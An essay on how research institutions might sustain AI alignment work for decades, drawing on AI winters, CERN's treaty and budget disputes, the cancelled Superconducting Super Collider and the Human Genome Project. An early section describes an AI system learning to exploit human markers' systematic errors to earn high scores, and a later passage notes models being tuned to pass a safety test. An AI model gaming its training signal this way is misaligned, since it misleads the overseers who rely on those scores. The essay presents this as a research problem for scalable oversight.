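# Designing research institutions that can sustain alignment work across decades

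## What alignment research is and what a lasting institution must survive

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend, including systems more capable than people. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, dates the field from Eliezer Yudkowsky's founding of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a small non-profit, which makes it about twenty-five years old. Until recently, most academics dismissed it as a fringe concern. Much of the work now happens inside AI companies and at non-profit institutes, funded by companies and a fairly small circle of donors. These arrangements are all recent, and whether any of them could sustain the work for several decades is a question about institutions as much as about AI. Researchers in other sciences have had longer to learn how to keep such work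 going.

### A problem the field studies

Developers commonly train an AI system by scoring its answers and adjusting it to make high-scoring answers more likely. This works as long as the scorers can tell good answers from bad ones. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*, a list of open problems from the company that makes the Claude models, compares a system whose scorers can't do this to a student taking tests written by a less intelligent teacher. The student may learn to write answers that earn high marks despite knowing they are flawed.

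Let R be the score the developer has, such as whether human markers judge an answer correct, and let R* be the score the developer wants, which is whether the answer is correct. Markers make mistakes, so R and R* differ. Often the gap does little harm. But if the mistakes are systematic, and the system is capable enough to predict where the markers will go wrong (R − R*), then training on R rewards it for exploiting their errors. More training makes the problem worse, and the markers cannot detect it by studying the scores, because the scores contain the same errors.

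Researchers call the search for a remedy scalable oversight, meaning supervision that keeps working as the system becomes more capable than its supervisors. One experiment on Anthropic's list, by Collin Burns and colleagues in 2023, used a weak AI model, GPT-2, as a stand-in for the fallible human. They trained the much stronger GPT-4 on GPT-2's answers and tested whether it would copy the mistakes or overcome them. GPT-4 did better than GPT-2, though not as well as it would have if trained on correct answers. Both models are now badly out of date, but the question of how to supervise a more capable system is still current.

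Some alignment work expires with the model it was for. Anthropic concedes that current measurements of alignment concentrate on fairly surface-level properties, which are good enough for today's chatbots and will not be for systems acting unsupervised in high-stakes settings. Its researchers also describe monitors that read a model's internal activity for signs of, say, insecure code. Such a monitor may fail when the data change, and a new model needs a new one. People who do this kind of research are in a hurry for good reason. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that three months at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. (A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time.)

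Other parts of the work are slow, and money speeds them up only somewhat. Theory is slow because nobody can schedule a good account of what it would mean for a system to be honest when no human can check its answers. AI may take over some of this theoretical work, though how soon is disputed. Training people is also slow. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, but the number of experienced mentors does not grow that fast.

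Trust probably takes the longest of all to build. Peer review, credentials and long apprenticeships slow a science down, but Transformer argues that they also earn it much of its public standing. Alignment researchers have largely bypassed them by publishing on their own forums, which gets results out in days but with less outside scrutiny. An institute may one day have to tell a government that a profitable system is unsafe. To be believed, it will need to have earned trust well before then.

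### Hype cycles

Such an institute must first survive the hype cycle, in which attention and money rise beyond what the research has delivered and then fall. AI has been through several of these cycles, and the troughs are called AI winters. An essay in Technology's Stories (2018) traces the pattern from 1956 to 1996 through researchers' promises about what AI would one day do. The essay points out that a promise commits the person who makes it to a course of action. It also gives the funder a standard for judging the work.

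The best-known case began in Britain in the 1960s, when a sizeable grant from the Science Research Council, then the country's main funder of university science, helped set up a department of machine intelligence at Edinburgh. By the early 1970s, according to the Royal Society (2025), the council was worried that British AI was not producing the results its researchers had promised. Members of the department were also quarrelling so badly that the university considered moving one research group out. Meanwhile, Edinburgh was pressing for an expensive American computer.

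The council's head, Brian Flowers, turned to the mathematician Sir James Lighthill. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that the council wanted the survey to help it decide on grant requests, and that Lighthill was a famous hydrodynamicist who claimed no previous acquaintance with the field. Lighthill (1973) divided the field into practical automation, computer studies of the nervous system, and general robot-building, which was supposed to connect the other two. He saw promise in the first two but little in robot-building, where much of Edinburgh's reputation lay.

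The survey was less detached than it looked. Agar (2020), in *What is science for?*, went through Lighthill's papers and found that the council had given him a preliminary steer and that he billed for thirty-nine days' work. On Agar's reading, the criticisms rested on a principle Lighthill held all his career, that the best research stays close to practical problems. That is a respectable view of what science is for, but a department founded on a different view was always going to do badly when judged by it.

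Accounts differ on how much damage followed. Wikipedia's *AI winter* gives the conventional chronology, in which British AI research fell sharply in 1973 and DARPA, the American military research agency, then cut funding for academic AI in 1973–74. The historian Thomas Haigh rejects the idea of a general collapse in his *Communications of the ACM* column *There Was No ‘First AI Winter’*. By his count, membership of the main American computing society's AI group rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978. American membership figures are weak evidence about Edinburgh, and the two accounts are easy enough to reconcile, since a field can grow while a department that depends on one funder gets into serious trouble.

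The second bust seems undisputed. In the 1980s governments and companies invested heavily in expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. Haigh, again writing in Communications of the ACM, says the real AI winter began when that bubble burst and lasted two decades. The market for Lisp machines, the specialised computers that ran much AI software, collapsed in 1987. A year later the Strategic Computing Initiative, an American military programme, cancelled new spending on AI.

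In *Implications for AI Research*, Ted Senator compares the present boom in language models with earlier AI booms. He notes that commercial hopes drive the booms, but the busts also affect research funding and fashions. An alignment institute could therefore lose its income because somebody else's product disappointed.

Booms also do harm by crowding people into the same topic. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to decode the algorithms inside a trained model, has recently attracted many students. In a 2024 paper, interpretability researchers Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave practical reasons for this, including that students need advisers and funders need grant recipients. The publication Transformer reported that Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of its work on the subject.

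### Capability shifts

A lasting institution would need more than steady funding, because the AI systems it studies keep changing. A capability shift is a change in what these systems can do, or in how they are built, that makes some research plans obsolete and others possible.

Large language models show how much the systems that alignment researchers study can change. Much early thinking about alignment pictured powerful AI as a rational agent, a program that plans how to achieve a definite goal. Experiments often used agents that learn by trial and error in games. If powerful AI takes that form, the natural research plan is to work out how to specify a goal safely. But Google introduced the transformer, a new neural network design, in 2017, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the next year. A language model first learns to predict text. It has no line of code in which anyone could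 write down a goal, and its behaviour depends on its training examples, its instructions and the persona it has picked up.

Plans for specifying goals became much less applicable to the systems that companies were building, and new questions replaced them. Anthropic's list includes two that would have made little sense as research topics in 2010: whether a model's written reasoning reflects the reasoning that produced its answer, and how a model's persona affects its behaviour in unfamiliar situations.

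The problem of the student and the weaker teacher survived the change intact, because it arises whenever a system is more capable than its graders. Some of the older worries about planning have also returned, now that developers have language models work alone on long tasks.

The shift also changed where people could do the research. Less than a decade ago, a university group could train a language model on a handful of graphics processors. By 2025, training a frontier model took more than 100,000 of them. A laboratory could have kept its staff, budget and sense of purpose through those years and still been unable to work directly with the systems it was founded to study.

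The pace is increasing. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this length the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

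The estimated doubling time looks more reliable than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the trend, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variant, whereas a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The reanalysis did not test whether METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the doubling time.

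Specialists also have trouble keeping up with AI progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made in mid-January, when the best measured horizon was about five hours. Her median forecast for the end of the year was 24 hours. By early March, a new model had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, and she already thought her forecast was much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate was very noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, so her revised view should also be treated with some caution.

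At the current rate, ten doublings would take three years, an ordinary length for a grant. That is a factor of about a thousand, which would turn 27 hours into about fourteen years of full-time work. The trend may well slow before then, but a research plan that makes sense only if it slows soon is risky.

### What counts as surviving

An organisation can survive after losing its purpose, or keep its purpose but stop being useful. Edinburgh is an example of the first. AI research continued there after 1973, but Donald Michie's robotics programme did not survive. In a 1982 letter quoted by Agar, Lighthill claimed that the change of direction after his report had helped the work flourish, while Michie "moved to the sidelines" and took early retirement. Lighthill was not a neutral judge of his own report. Another review that year recommended a significant upgrade of Edinburgh's staff and facilities,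 which suggests that the group was worth saving and perhaps also that it had lacked resources.

That was largely a mission change, an open decision to alter an institution's purpose. Mission drift, a gradual move away from the stated purpose that nobody openly decides on, is harder to catch. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer a review process in which policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Researchers became less willing to start projects they expected to be refused. This is one anonymous account, but it is easy to believe that a line of research could stop this way without anyone forbidding it.

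Loss of usefulness can be even harder to notice. An institute whose researchers keep studying a kind of AI that nobody builds any more may look healthy from the inside because it still publishes papers and fills posts. The remedies for drift and obsolescence also conflict. A purpose defined tightly enough to prevent drift may tie the institute to last decade's technology, while the freedom to follow each change in AI capabilities also allows it to drift.

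### Five questions for any research institution

For an institution's survival, the size of its budget matters less than how much notice it gets before funding stops. A single funder that reviews its grants every few years can end a programme in one meeting. Several funders with separate reasons for paying are less likely to leave together, though a general downturn may still cause them all to withdraw.

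Formal authority to change an institution's purpose may rest with a board, a group of member states or a parent company, but others sometimes hold the practical power. The Science Research Council did not run the Edinburgh department, yet it put the department's whole direction in question by commissioning a report.

*Who chooses the research?* The people who maintain the institution's purpose need not be the ones who choose its projects, and after a capability shift there are good reasons to leave that choice to those closest to the work. The risk is that fashion or one person's enthusiasm will determine what gets studied. According to a sociologist whom Agar cites, Michie favoured a "rather swashbuckling" style of directing large team projects.

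*How is progress judged?* Lighthill's critics objected to his categories as much as to his verdict. McCarthy complained that if the categories were taken seriously, "most AI researchers lose intellectual contact with Lighthill immediately." Alignment has a worse version of this problem. Anthropic asks what would justify widely releasing a model that is capable of extremely harmful actions but generally avoids them in the laboratory. That question has no settled answer, so funders have no agreed test for whether ten years of alignment research have succeeded.

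An institution may end because its money runs out, its host loses patience, or it finishes what it set out to do. A programme that closes on schedule with its work done has served its purpose better than one that stays open for the sake of its staff.

Asking these questions only of famous institutions would give misleading answers. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone monopoly, are well known partly because they lasted long enough to become so. Suppose that nine in ten research institutes start out with a forceful director, and that having one makes no difference to whether they last. Anyone who studied only the survivors would find that nine in ten had started with forceful directors, and might conclude that a lasting institute needs one. Researchers can catch this mistake by also studying closed institutes, disbanded teams,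 and the years in which the survivors nearly failed.

That correction is only partial, because the record of failures is also biased. The technology podcast network TWiT, summarising an interview with Haigh, traced the story of a 1970s freeze mainly to insiders at a few privileged laboratories that had lost easy government money. Small institutes that closed without famous alumni to complain have mostly left no account.

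## CERN: a treaty, shared costs and a narrow purpose

CERN is a particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 25 member states fund under a treaty. Its staff build accelerators, which make particles collide at nearly the speed of light so that physicists can study what comes out. The current one, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), runs in a circular tunnel 27 kilometres long. Physicists used it to discover the Higgs boson, a particle that helps explain why other particles have mass, in 2012. CERN plans to run the LHC until 2041, when the laboratory will be nearly ninety years old. Proposals for an international AI laboratory often use CERN as a model.

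CERN's members have repeatedly tried to pay less, and Spain left for more than a decade. These disputes are the best evidence of the treaty's value, but understanding them requires knowing its rules.

### How the treaty works

Article II of CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953) confines the organisation to fundamental research on high-energy particles and to international co-operation in related physics. CERN may not do work for military requirements and must make its results generally available.

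The article requires every CERN laboratory to include at least one accelerator and, as amended in 1971, lists particular machines by their energies. This list would soon have become a hindrance without another clause, which allows "any other programme" within the article's terms if two-thirds of all members approve it. Changing the article itself requires written acceptance from every member. The members can therefore replace the machines without much difficulty, but any one government can block a change to CERN's purpose.

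Preventing drift by writing a narrow purpose into a treaty suits particle physics particularly well, because protons behave today as they did in 1954. AI systems, however, change. If governments had founded an alignment laboratory in 2010 and written its treaty around agents with explicit goals, they would have needed to amend it within a decade, and any signatory could have vetoed the amendment.

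The members govern through a Council, to which each state sends up to two delegates. Each state has one vote, whatever it pays.

| Decision | Support required | States needed if all 25 vote |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the yearly budget | Two-thirds of members voting | 17 |
| Start or redefine a programme | Two-thirds of all members | 17 |
| Appoint or dismiss the Director-General | Two-thirds of all members | 17 |
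| Admit a new member | Every member | 25 |
| Amend the Convention | Every member, in writing | 25 |
| Leave | Notice from the departing member | 1 |

CERN's member states pay into a common budget. Each state's contribution is based on its national income, averaged over the latest three years with available figures, though the Council can make allowances for a member in difficulty. ITER, the international fusion project, relies much more on in-kind contributions, meaning that members supply parts, buildings or staff instead of cash. CERN's Director-General and staff may not seek or accept instructions from any government, and the member states agree not to influence them.

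Giving each member state one vote is awkward when their contributions are so unequal. On the 2026 figures, the seventeen smallest contributors together pay about 23 per cent of the total, yet they have enough votes to pass a budget against the other eight. The large contributors gained some protection in 1994. Along with the approval of the LHC, CERN (1994) announced a "double majority" rule, under which the Finance Committee's budget recommendations would need support from most members and from members paying 70 per cent of the budget. The committee's later terms of reference (CERN, 2022) count abstentions as votes against. With every state present, Germany cannot block a recommendation alone, but it can with Britain, France or Italy.

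The committee can delay a vote but not prevent it. Under its revised rules of procedure (CERN, 2023), the Council may vote on a proposal that the committee has twice failed to recommend. Delegates generally try to reach consensus well before then.

The Council votes on the budget every year, but since 1962 it has worked with forward estimates, under an arrangement called the Bannier procedure. CERN's *Approval of the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) Project* (1994) contains a draft resolution that adapted this procedure for the LHC. The draft provided for five years of estimates, renewed annually, and treated members' expected contributions as firm. The Council could raise them only if nobody objected, and lower them only by a two-thirds vote. A government that wants to pay less must therefore persuade most of the others, obtain special treatment or leave.

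### If Germany left

A member leaves by giving written notice, and its withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year, which at CERN is the calendar year. The remaining membership therefore ranges from about twelve months, for notice given in late December, to almost two years, for notice given in early January.

Germany is CERN's largest contributor. According to CERN's *Member States' Contributions*, its share for 2026 is 20.4 per cent, or 252 million Swiss francs out of 1,232 million. If a member with share s leaves, each remaining member must pay 1/(1 − s) times its previous contribution to keep the budget whole. If Germany left, the others would each have to pay 1/0.796 times as much, an increase of about 26 per cent. Britain would pay 233 million francs instead of 186 million, and Estonia 2.6 million instead of 2.1 million. If the remaining members refused to pay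 more, the budget would fall by a fifth.

The increase for the remaining members grows faster than the departing share, s. If Britain left along with Germany, s would be 0.355 and the others would have to pay 55 per cent more, which they seem very unlikely to do.

The members do share small losses this way. In March 2026, CERN decided to waive Ukraine's contribution of about one million francs, as it had in the three previous years, and to divide the gap among the member states in proportion to their payments (CERN, 2026). Germany's share is roughly 209,000 francs. Agreeing to cover such a small sum is little evidence of whether the same governments would cover 252 million.

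The Convention delays a member's withdrawal by at least a year and gives governments a reason to hesitate before leaving. A state that joins late must make a special payment towards the capital that others have already spent, so a government that leaves cannot count on returning cheaply.

### When members wanted to pay less

Spain joined in 1961 and soon had trouble paying. CERN's *Spain quits* records that the other members reduced its contributions by 50, 35 and 20 per cent for 1964, 1965 and 1966. When the Spanish government asked for a further 35 per cent reduction from 1967 onwards, the Finance Committee refused. Spain's withdrawal took effect at the end of 1968, and the Council formally noted it the following June.

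Physics Today's *Plans for Spain to rejoin CERN* (1982) reports that Spain had left saying it could not afford its share of a budget that was rising to pay for a new accelerator. Spain applied to return once the budget was flat, and rejoined in 1983. CERN's *Spain rejoins* describes this as the start of a renaissance in Spanish particle physics, which suggests that the departure had hurt Spanish physicists more than it hurt CERN.

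Britain was a bigger problem. In 1985 a committee under John Kendrew, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, recommended that the country cut its spending on particle physics by at least 25 per cent by 1991. The committee praised the field but thought other sciences were underfunded. Physics Today's *British particle physicists reject proposed cuts for CERN* also gives a more mundane cause. A recalculation of national incomes and then a weaker pound each raised Britain's contribution by about 15 per cent, or nearly a third in total. The Science and Engineering Research Council, which funded much of British science, had to pay the increase from its general budget, so British chemists and biologists could reasonably feel that they were paying for the weaker pound. CERN's Director-General, Herwig Schopper, wanted Britain to give CERN its own budget line, as many other members did.

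Christopher Llewellyn Smith, an Oxford physicist who had advised Kendrew's committee, objected that cutting Britain's contribution by a quarter amounted to cutting CERN's whole budget by a quarter. He saw no prospect of new contributors filling the gap by 1991. On those assumptions, CERN would have lost less money if Britain had left, and Physics Today concluded that the laboratory would prefer this.

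Britain next proposed a review of CERN itself, led by the French physicist Anatole Abragam, to look for savings that would reduce every member's subscription (Hansard, 1987). The reviewers criticised much about CERN but found few immediate savings. They wanted it to cut 500 of its 3,500 staff within two years and warned that an ageing workforce would otherwise paralyse it. But Turney pointed out in *Report Critical of CERN Fails to Identify Savings* that paying people to leave costs money at first.

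The government announced in December 1988 that Britain would stay in CERN, after its threat to leave had produced real reforms and a discount. By then, Physics Today reported, the Council had offered early retirement, planned to cut staff and agreed a new way of calculating dues from 1990, which would favour Britain mainly at Italy's expense. The education secretary, Kenneth Baker, told Parliament that CERN had made sufficient progress but that Britain expected more on costs (Hansard, 1988).

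In August 1996, less than two years after the Council approved the LHC, Germany said that it needed to pay less, though it was already paying a reduced rate because of the cost of reunification. According to Physics Today's *CERN Council Decides to Build LHC Now—and Pay for It Later* (1997), the other members would not give Germany a second special reduction, so any cut had to apply to everyone. Germany threatened to withdraw and rejoin on different terms. Britain and a few others also asked for steep cuts.

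Llewellyn Smith was by now Director-General. Germany and Britain together supplied more than a third of the budget, and he told Physics Today that "outvoting them wouldn't lead to a stable solution." Each member state still had one vote, but nobody thought it wise to outvote the two. According to CERN (1996), the members agreed by consensus to reduce contributions from the 1994 plan by 7.5 per cent in 1997, 8.5 per cent from 1998 to 2000, and 9.3 per cent after that.

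They also protected the LHC, so CERN had to cut elsewhere. It reduced pay by 2.5 per cent in exchange for extra leave and extended the LHC payments to 2008. It had already closed two productive experimental facilities, including the one where physicists had just made antihydrogen. One CERN physicist told Physics Today that he would accept a larger pay cut himself, but thought the cut was unfair to technicians and administrators who had no interest in finding the Higgs. In 2010, the Council reduced contributions by 135 million francs over five years. Again it spared the LHC and slowed other programmes, according to *CERN Approves Revised Plan* (2010).

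The treaty has kept CERN's largest project going through all of these disputes, but this has hurt smaller projects. Physicists could accept that because they broadly agreed on which machine mattered most. Alignment researchers have no similar consensus, so an institute that protected one large project over everything else might be protecting the wrong one after the next capability shift.

The break with Russia put a different kind of strain on CERN. Russia had never been a member, but it was an observer and had a co-operation agreement. Such agreements normally run for five years and renew automatically unless one party gives at least six months' notice (CERN, 2023). The Council suspended Russia's observer status within two weeks of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but it let the agreement run until it expired on 30 November 2024.

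The sums were modest. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) puts Russia's planned contributions at 2.3 million francs a year for running experiments, plus 50 million francs' worth of parts for upgrades. The loss of people mattered more, as about 1,000 scientists from institutes in Russia had worked at CERN before the invasion. The long delay gave experimental teams time to hand over tasks, and about 90 scientists found posts elsewhere that let them stay.

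Several hundred of the 1,000 belonged to the Joint Institute for Nuclear Research at Dubna, near Moscow. CERN kept a limited collaboration with the institute because it is formally an international organisation. Critics replied that nearly 80 per cent of the institute's budget comes from Russia and that it works with sanctioned Russian institutes. Others thought CERN had already cut too many ties, given its history of bringing scientists together across hostile borders. The Convention does little to settle the disagreement, because it bans military work by CERN but doesn't address what CERN's partners do at home.

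### The American machine that Congress cancelled

While CERN was planning the LHC, the United States was building a much larger collider in Texas, the Superconducting Super Collider. It was to have a ring 87 kilometres round and almost three times the LHC's collision energy. Congress cancelled it in October 1993. By then the project had cost about $2 billion and, according to *The great high-energy write-off* (Robinson, 2015), taken 10,000 person-years of work.

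Unlike CERN, the collider had to compete each year with energy and water projects for funding from Congress, which usually gave it less than it needed. The shortfalls delayed construction, and the delays raised the cost, which made the next year's request harder to defend. The House of Representatives had voted 331 to 92 for construction in 1989, but that large majority did not prevent the project's cancellation four years later.

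Historians and physicists have offered at least a dozen explanations for the cancellation of the Superconducting Super Collider. *The Demise of the Superconducting Super Collider* (Riordan, 2000) emphasizes the end of the Cold War, which changed American priorities for science just as Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Scientific American's *The Supercollider That Never Was* cites both a cost-tracking system that managers never fully put in place and a lack of partners. Planners had expected $2.6 billion from Texas and foreign governments. Texas promised $900 million of this and had delivered $400 million when the project ended, and no major foreign contribution arrived.

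After many years of research on the Superconducting Super Collider, Riordan (2016) concluded that it was too large and expensive for one country to pursue more or less alone. The Reagan administration had presented it as a way to restore American leadership, which was a poor way to attract partners. Riordan estimates that building on an empty site in Texas, instead of beside Fermilab, the existing accelerator laboratory near Chicago, added about $2 billion to the cost. The new site also needed a staff hired from scratch, and the physicists clashed with engineers recruited from the defence industry. Riordan thinks a smaller collider at Fermilab would probably have survived.

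If he is right, yearly appropriations cannot be the whole explanation, since the smaller machine would have faced the same Congress. The International Space Station went through similar annual fights and still got built. But yearly votes do give opponents a new chance to kill a project whenever it is in trouble, and this one was in trouble for several years in a row.

The LHC's estimated cost also rose, from 2.8 billion francs in 1996 to more than 4.3 billion in 2009. When a large overrun emerged in 2001, the Council dealt with it among its own delegates, whereas the director of the Texas collider had to testify under oath before a congressional subcommittee. Riordan credits CERN's Council with shielding its scientists from this sort of politics, but he gives at least as much weight to an experienced team, a single capable project manager and an existing tunnel, none of which a treaty would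 have supplied.

The cancellation also helped CERN directly. It left many American physicists without a machine, and CERN asked the US government to contribute to the LHC if its physicists were going to use it. The government tentatively committed $530 million in kind. Together with money and parts from Japan, Canada, India and Russia, this allowed CERN to build the LHC in one stage instead of two, even though its members were cutting their payments.

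### Choosing the next machine

The Convention keeps CERN in particle physics without specifying what to build next. The Council uses the European Strategy for Particle Physics for that, a plan it updates every few years after consulting the field. The 2020 update gave top priority, after the LHC, to a collider that would produce Higgs bosons in large numbers by colliding electrons with positrons, their antimatter counterparts. CERN then spent several years on a feasibility study, which it published in March 2025.

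The latest round began in March 2024 and drew on more than 260 written submissions, according to CERN Courier's *CERN Council updates the European Strategy* (2026). A strategy group agreed on its recommendations in December 2025. On 22 May 2026, in Budapest, the Council named the electron–positron version of the Future Circular Collider as the preferred successor to the LHC. It would run in a new circular tunnel about 91 kilometres long and produce about 2.7 million Higgs bosons over fifteen years.

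The Council has not yet decided whether to build the machine. CERN says its management must first work out a feasible funding plan so that the Council can decide by 2028. France and Switzerland, which the tunnel would run under, will also hold public consultations. If approved, the machine would start operating in the mid-2040s, so the physicists who run it may still be in school today.

The LHC's successor would cost about €16 billion, more than all the members' contributions over ten years at the 2026 rate. WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) expects difficult negotiations over the cost. Feresin (2026), in *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?*, describes the science as settled but the funding as far from settled.

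In December 2025 CERN (2025) announced that private donors had pledged about €860 million towards the collider, the first private offer to help fund one of its flagship projects. The donors include the Breakthrough Prize Foundation, a fund set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, and the entrepreneurs John Elkann and Xavier Niel. The sum is large by CERN's standards, since the foundation CERN set up in 2014 to raise donations had collected a little over 17 million francs by then, according to its *Two-Hundred-and-Twenty-Fifth Session of the Council* (2025). But the pledges would cover only about 5 per cent of the collider's cost. The Convention permits gifts as long as their conditions do not conflict with CERN's purposes, and donors get no vote.

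People have long suspected that an institution built around machines will always find that it needs a larger one. Kendrew's committee came close to saying so in 1985. It argued that particle physics should slow down whatever the state of public finances, with longer gaps between machines, and Kendrew himself thought that the field would eventually "price itself out of the market." The Strategy process does little to ease this worry, because most of the people it consults are particle physicists choosing among colliders. If the best use of €16 billion were in another science, the process would be unlikely to show it.

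Llewellyn Smith called the advice to slow down "extremely patronizing", with some justification. The committee's own figures showed that particle physics had fallen from 33 to 20 per cent of the research council's budget in a decade. CERN's machines had grown much faster than its income, largely because its engineers kept reusing old tunnels and equipment. Riordan adds that the Council's delegates represent ministries with other sciences to fund, which gives them a reason to refuse CERN's requests.

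Physicists also defend the new collider on scientific grounds. The LHC found the Higgs boson, but a machine designed to produce it cleanly could measure it far more precisely, and small deviations from the predicted values might reveal unknown particles or forces. Jorgen D'Hondt, who directs the Dutch particle physics institute Nikhef and sat on the strategy group, said in Nikhef's *CERN Council plans for decision on new accelerator in 2028* (2026) that the scientific community had spoken "clearly and unequivocally" in favour. Canelli (2026), in *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth*, also considers the scientific case clear, though she remembers the sadness at Fermilab after the Super Collider was cancelled and does not take construction for granted. She is a physicist and a vice-president of the CERN Council, so she is well informed but hardly detached.

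The cost-saving argument is weaker this time, because the new collider cannot use the LHC's tunnel. Its supporters answer that a later, more powerful proton collider could reuse the new tunnel, which would save money if anyone builds that later machine. The case for the new collider therefore already includes its successor, more or less as the sceptics had predicted.

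## The Human Genome Project: a fixed goal and an end date

The Human Genome Project, which ran from 1990 to 2003, was an international effort to work out the order of the roughly 3 billion bases, the chemical letters A, C, G and T, in human DNA. Biologists needed to produce a first human sequence only once, so the project could have an end date. CERN has never had one, and its members argue over the next machine whenever the current one ages. The genome project's planners expected the work to take about fifteen years and cost about $200 million a year, or $3 billion in all.

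### Two agencies and ninety days' notice

Robert Sinsheimer, chancellor of the University of California at Santa Cruz, convened the first serious discussion of sequencing the human genome in 1985. Many biologists thought the idea crazy or at best premature, according to *The Human Genome Project*, a 2003 account by Collins, Morgan and Patrinos, three of the people who ended up running the project. *Notes from a Revolution*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the Nobel laureate David Baltimore thought the job would take 100 years. That was a fair estimate at the time, because the best-equipped laboratories could read about 1,000 bases a day, and eighty of them would have needed a century.

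The US Department of Energy (DOE), which had long studied how radiation affects genes, began funding genome research in 1986. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, soon joined, and Congress gave each agency a separate budget line for the work for the 1988 fiscal year. Cook-Deegan (1991), in *The Human Genome Project*, regards this as the pivotal event in the project's creation. CERN's director had also wanted a separate budget line from Britain.

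NIH and DOE signed a memorandum of understanding in 1988 and reprinted it in their first joint plan, *Understanding Our Genetic Inheritance* (1990). The memorandum set up a joint advisory subcommittee that met every quarter and a working group with equal numbers from each agency. Either agency could end the agreement on ninety days' notice, whereas a CERN member must wait at least a year to leave. An agreement so easy to end can't have held the project together. The agencies more likely stayed because each had its own money from Congress and both were working from the same plan.

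The partnership was not quite equal. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, led the NIH side from 1988 and, according to a management study for The Business of Government, captured control of the project for NIH. When he left in 1992, some people feared the project would fall behind, but Francis Collins took over the following year and the work continued.

Other countries joined without a treaty or a common budget. Each paid for its own laboratories, and the American agencies generally refused to fund foreign projects because they wanted other governments to contribute. DOE counts about eighteen countries that took part, but the sequence came from twenty centres in six of them (China, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and the United States). The largest British funder was the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity that could commit money without waiting for politicians. Collins and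 his co-authors believed the project would have gone less smoothly if they had tried to organise it through heads of state and health ministers.

### A price for each base

In 1990, sequencing a base to an adequate standard cost $2 to $5. At that price, sequencing the genome's 3 billion bases would have cost $6 billion to $15 billion, or two to five times the project's whole budget. The agencies therefore decided not to consider any large sequencing project, even of one human chromosome, until the price fell to 50 cents a base, which would bring the total to $1.5 billion. Meanwhile, researchers would map the human chromosomes, sequence simpler organisms such as yeast, and develop better machines.

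The maps were useful in their own right. They gave the positions of known landmarks in the DNA, or markers, which helped geneticists find disease genes long before anyone had the full sequence. Collins and colleagues compared the project's goals with its results in 2003:

| Measure | Goal | Result | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic map | 600 to 1,500 markers | 3,000 markers | September 1994 |
| Physical map | 30,000 markers | 52,000 markers | October 1998 |
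| Sequencing rate | 500 million bases a year | 1,400 million bases a year | November 2002 |
| Cost of a finished base | 25 cents | 9 cents | November 2002 |
| Finished sequence | 95% of the gene-containing part, at 99.99% accuracy | 98%, at the same accuracy | April 2003 |

The comparison makes the project look a little better than it was, because the planners had revised some goals along the way. The 1990 plan called for a physical map with a marker about every 100,000 bases, or 30,000 in all, by 1995. The finished map had far more markers but was three years late.

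The first plan had also focused on cost when speed was the greater obstacle. By 1993 the 50-cent price looked achievable by 1996, but Collins and Galas, in *A New Five-Year Plan for the U.S. Human Genome Project*, warned that laboratories would still be far too slow. They set a target of 50 million bases a year by 1998. Even at that rate the human genome would take sixty years, so they relied on capacity continuing to grow exponentially. Because speed was as easy to measure as cost, the planners could see the problem and correct it twelve years before the project's end date.

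The agencies had also planned to support 600 trainees a year, but there was not enough capacity to train that many people across biology, engineering and computing. The 1993 plan dropped the figure and emphasized quality instead.

Centres might have done careless work to meet their targets for speed and cost, so the project had two other centres check randomly chosen files from each one. NIH staff also tracked every centre's output through weekly reports. NIH expanded the centres that did well and phased out those that fell behind, and even a centre that met its goals was not guaranteed funding.

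Alignment researchers have nothing comparable to count. If a funder ranked alignment teams by their models' scores on a safety test and closed the lowest-scoring teams, the others would have a strong reason to produce models that were good at the test. This is the same problem as in the example of the student and the weaker teacher. The genome project largely avoided it because another laboratory could sequence the same DNA and find the mistakes.

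Clear targets did not guarantee full funding. The project received $134.8 million in 1991, almost exactly what its planners thought it needed, but in 1993 it received $170.6 million against a projected need of $218.9 million, a shortfall of 22 per cent. That year Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider, which had also been underfunded. The genome project probably survived partly because it was easy to divide. A delay still left researchers with partial maps they could use, whereas a partly built collider could not run experiments. The genome project's unit costs were also falling, while the collider's total cost kept rising.

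### Room for new methods

The 1990 planners did not know which technology would complete the project and admitted it might still be at the design stage. They paid for improvements to existing machines and encouraged several more speculative approaches, including mass spectrometry, scanning tunnelling microscopes, and capillary electrophoresis, which separates pieces of DNA in very thin tubes. Capillary machines became central to the final stage of the project, although they worked badly for the first few months after the centres installed them in 1999.

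The planners also looked for a way to combine physical maps that laboratories had made with different techniques, because the results could not be directly compared. In 1989 a group of scientists proposed describing every map in terms of short DNA sequences that each occur only once in the genome. Any laboratory could look up such a sequence in a database and find the same place in the DNA without needing a sample from the people who had mapped it. A team could then change its technique without making its earlier maps useless.

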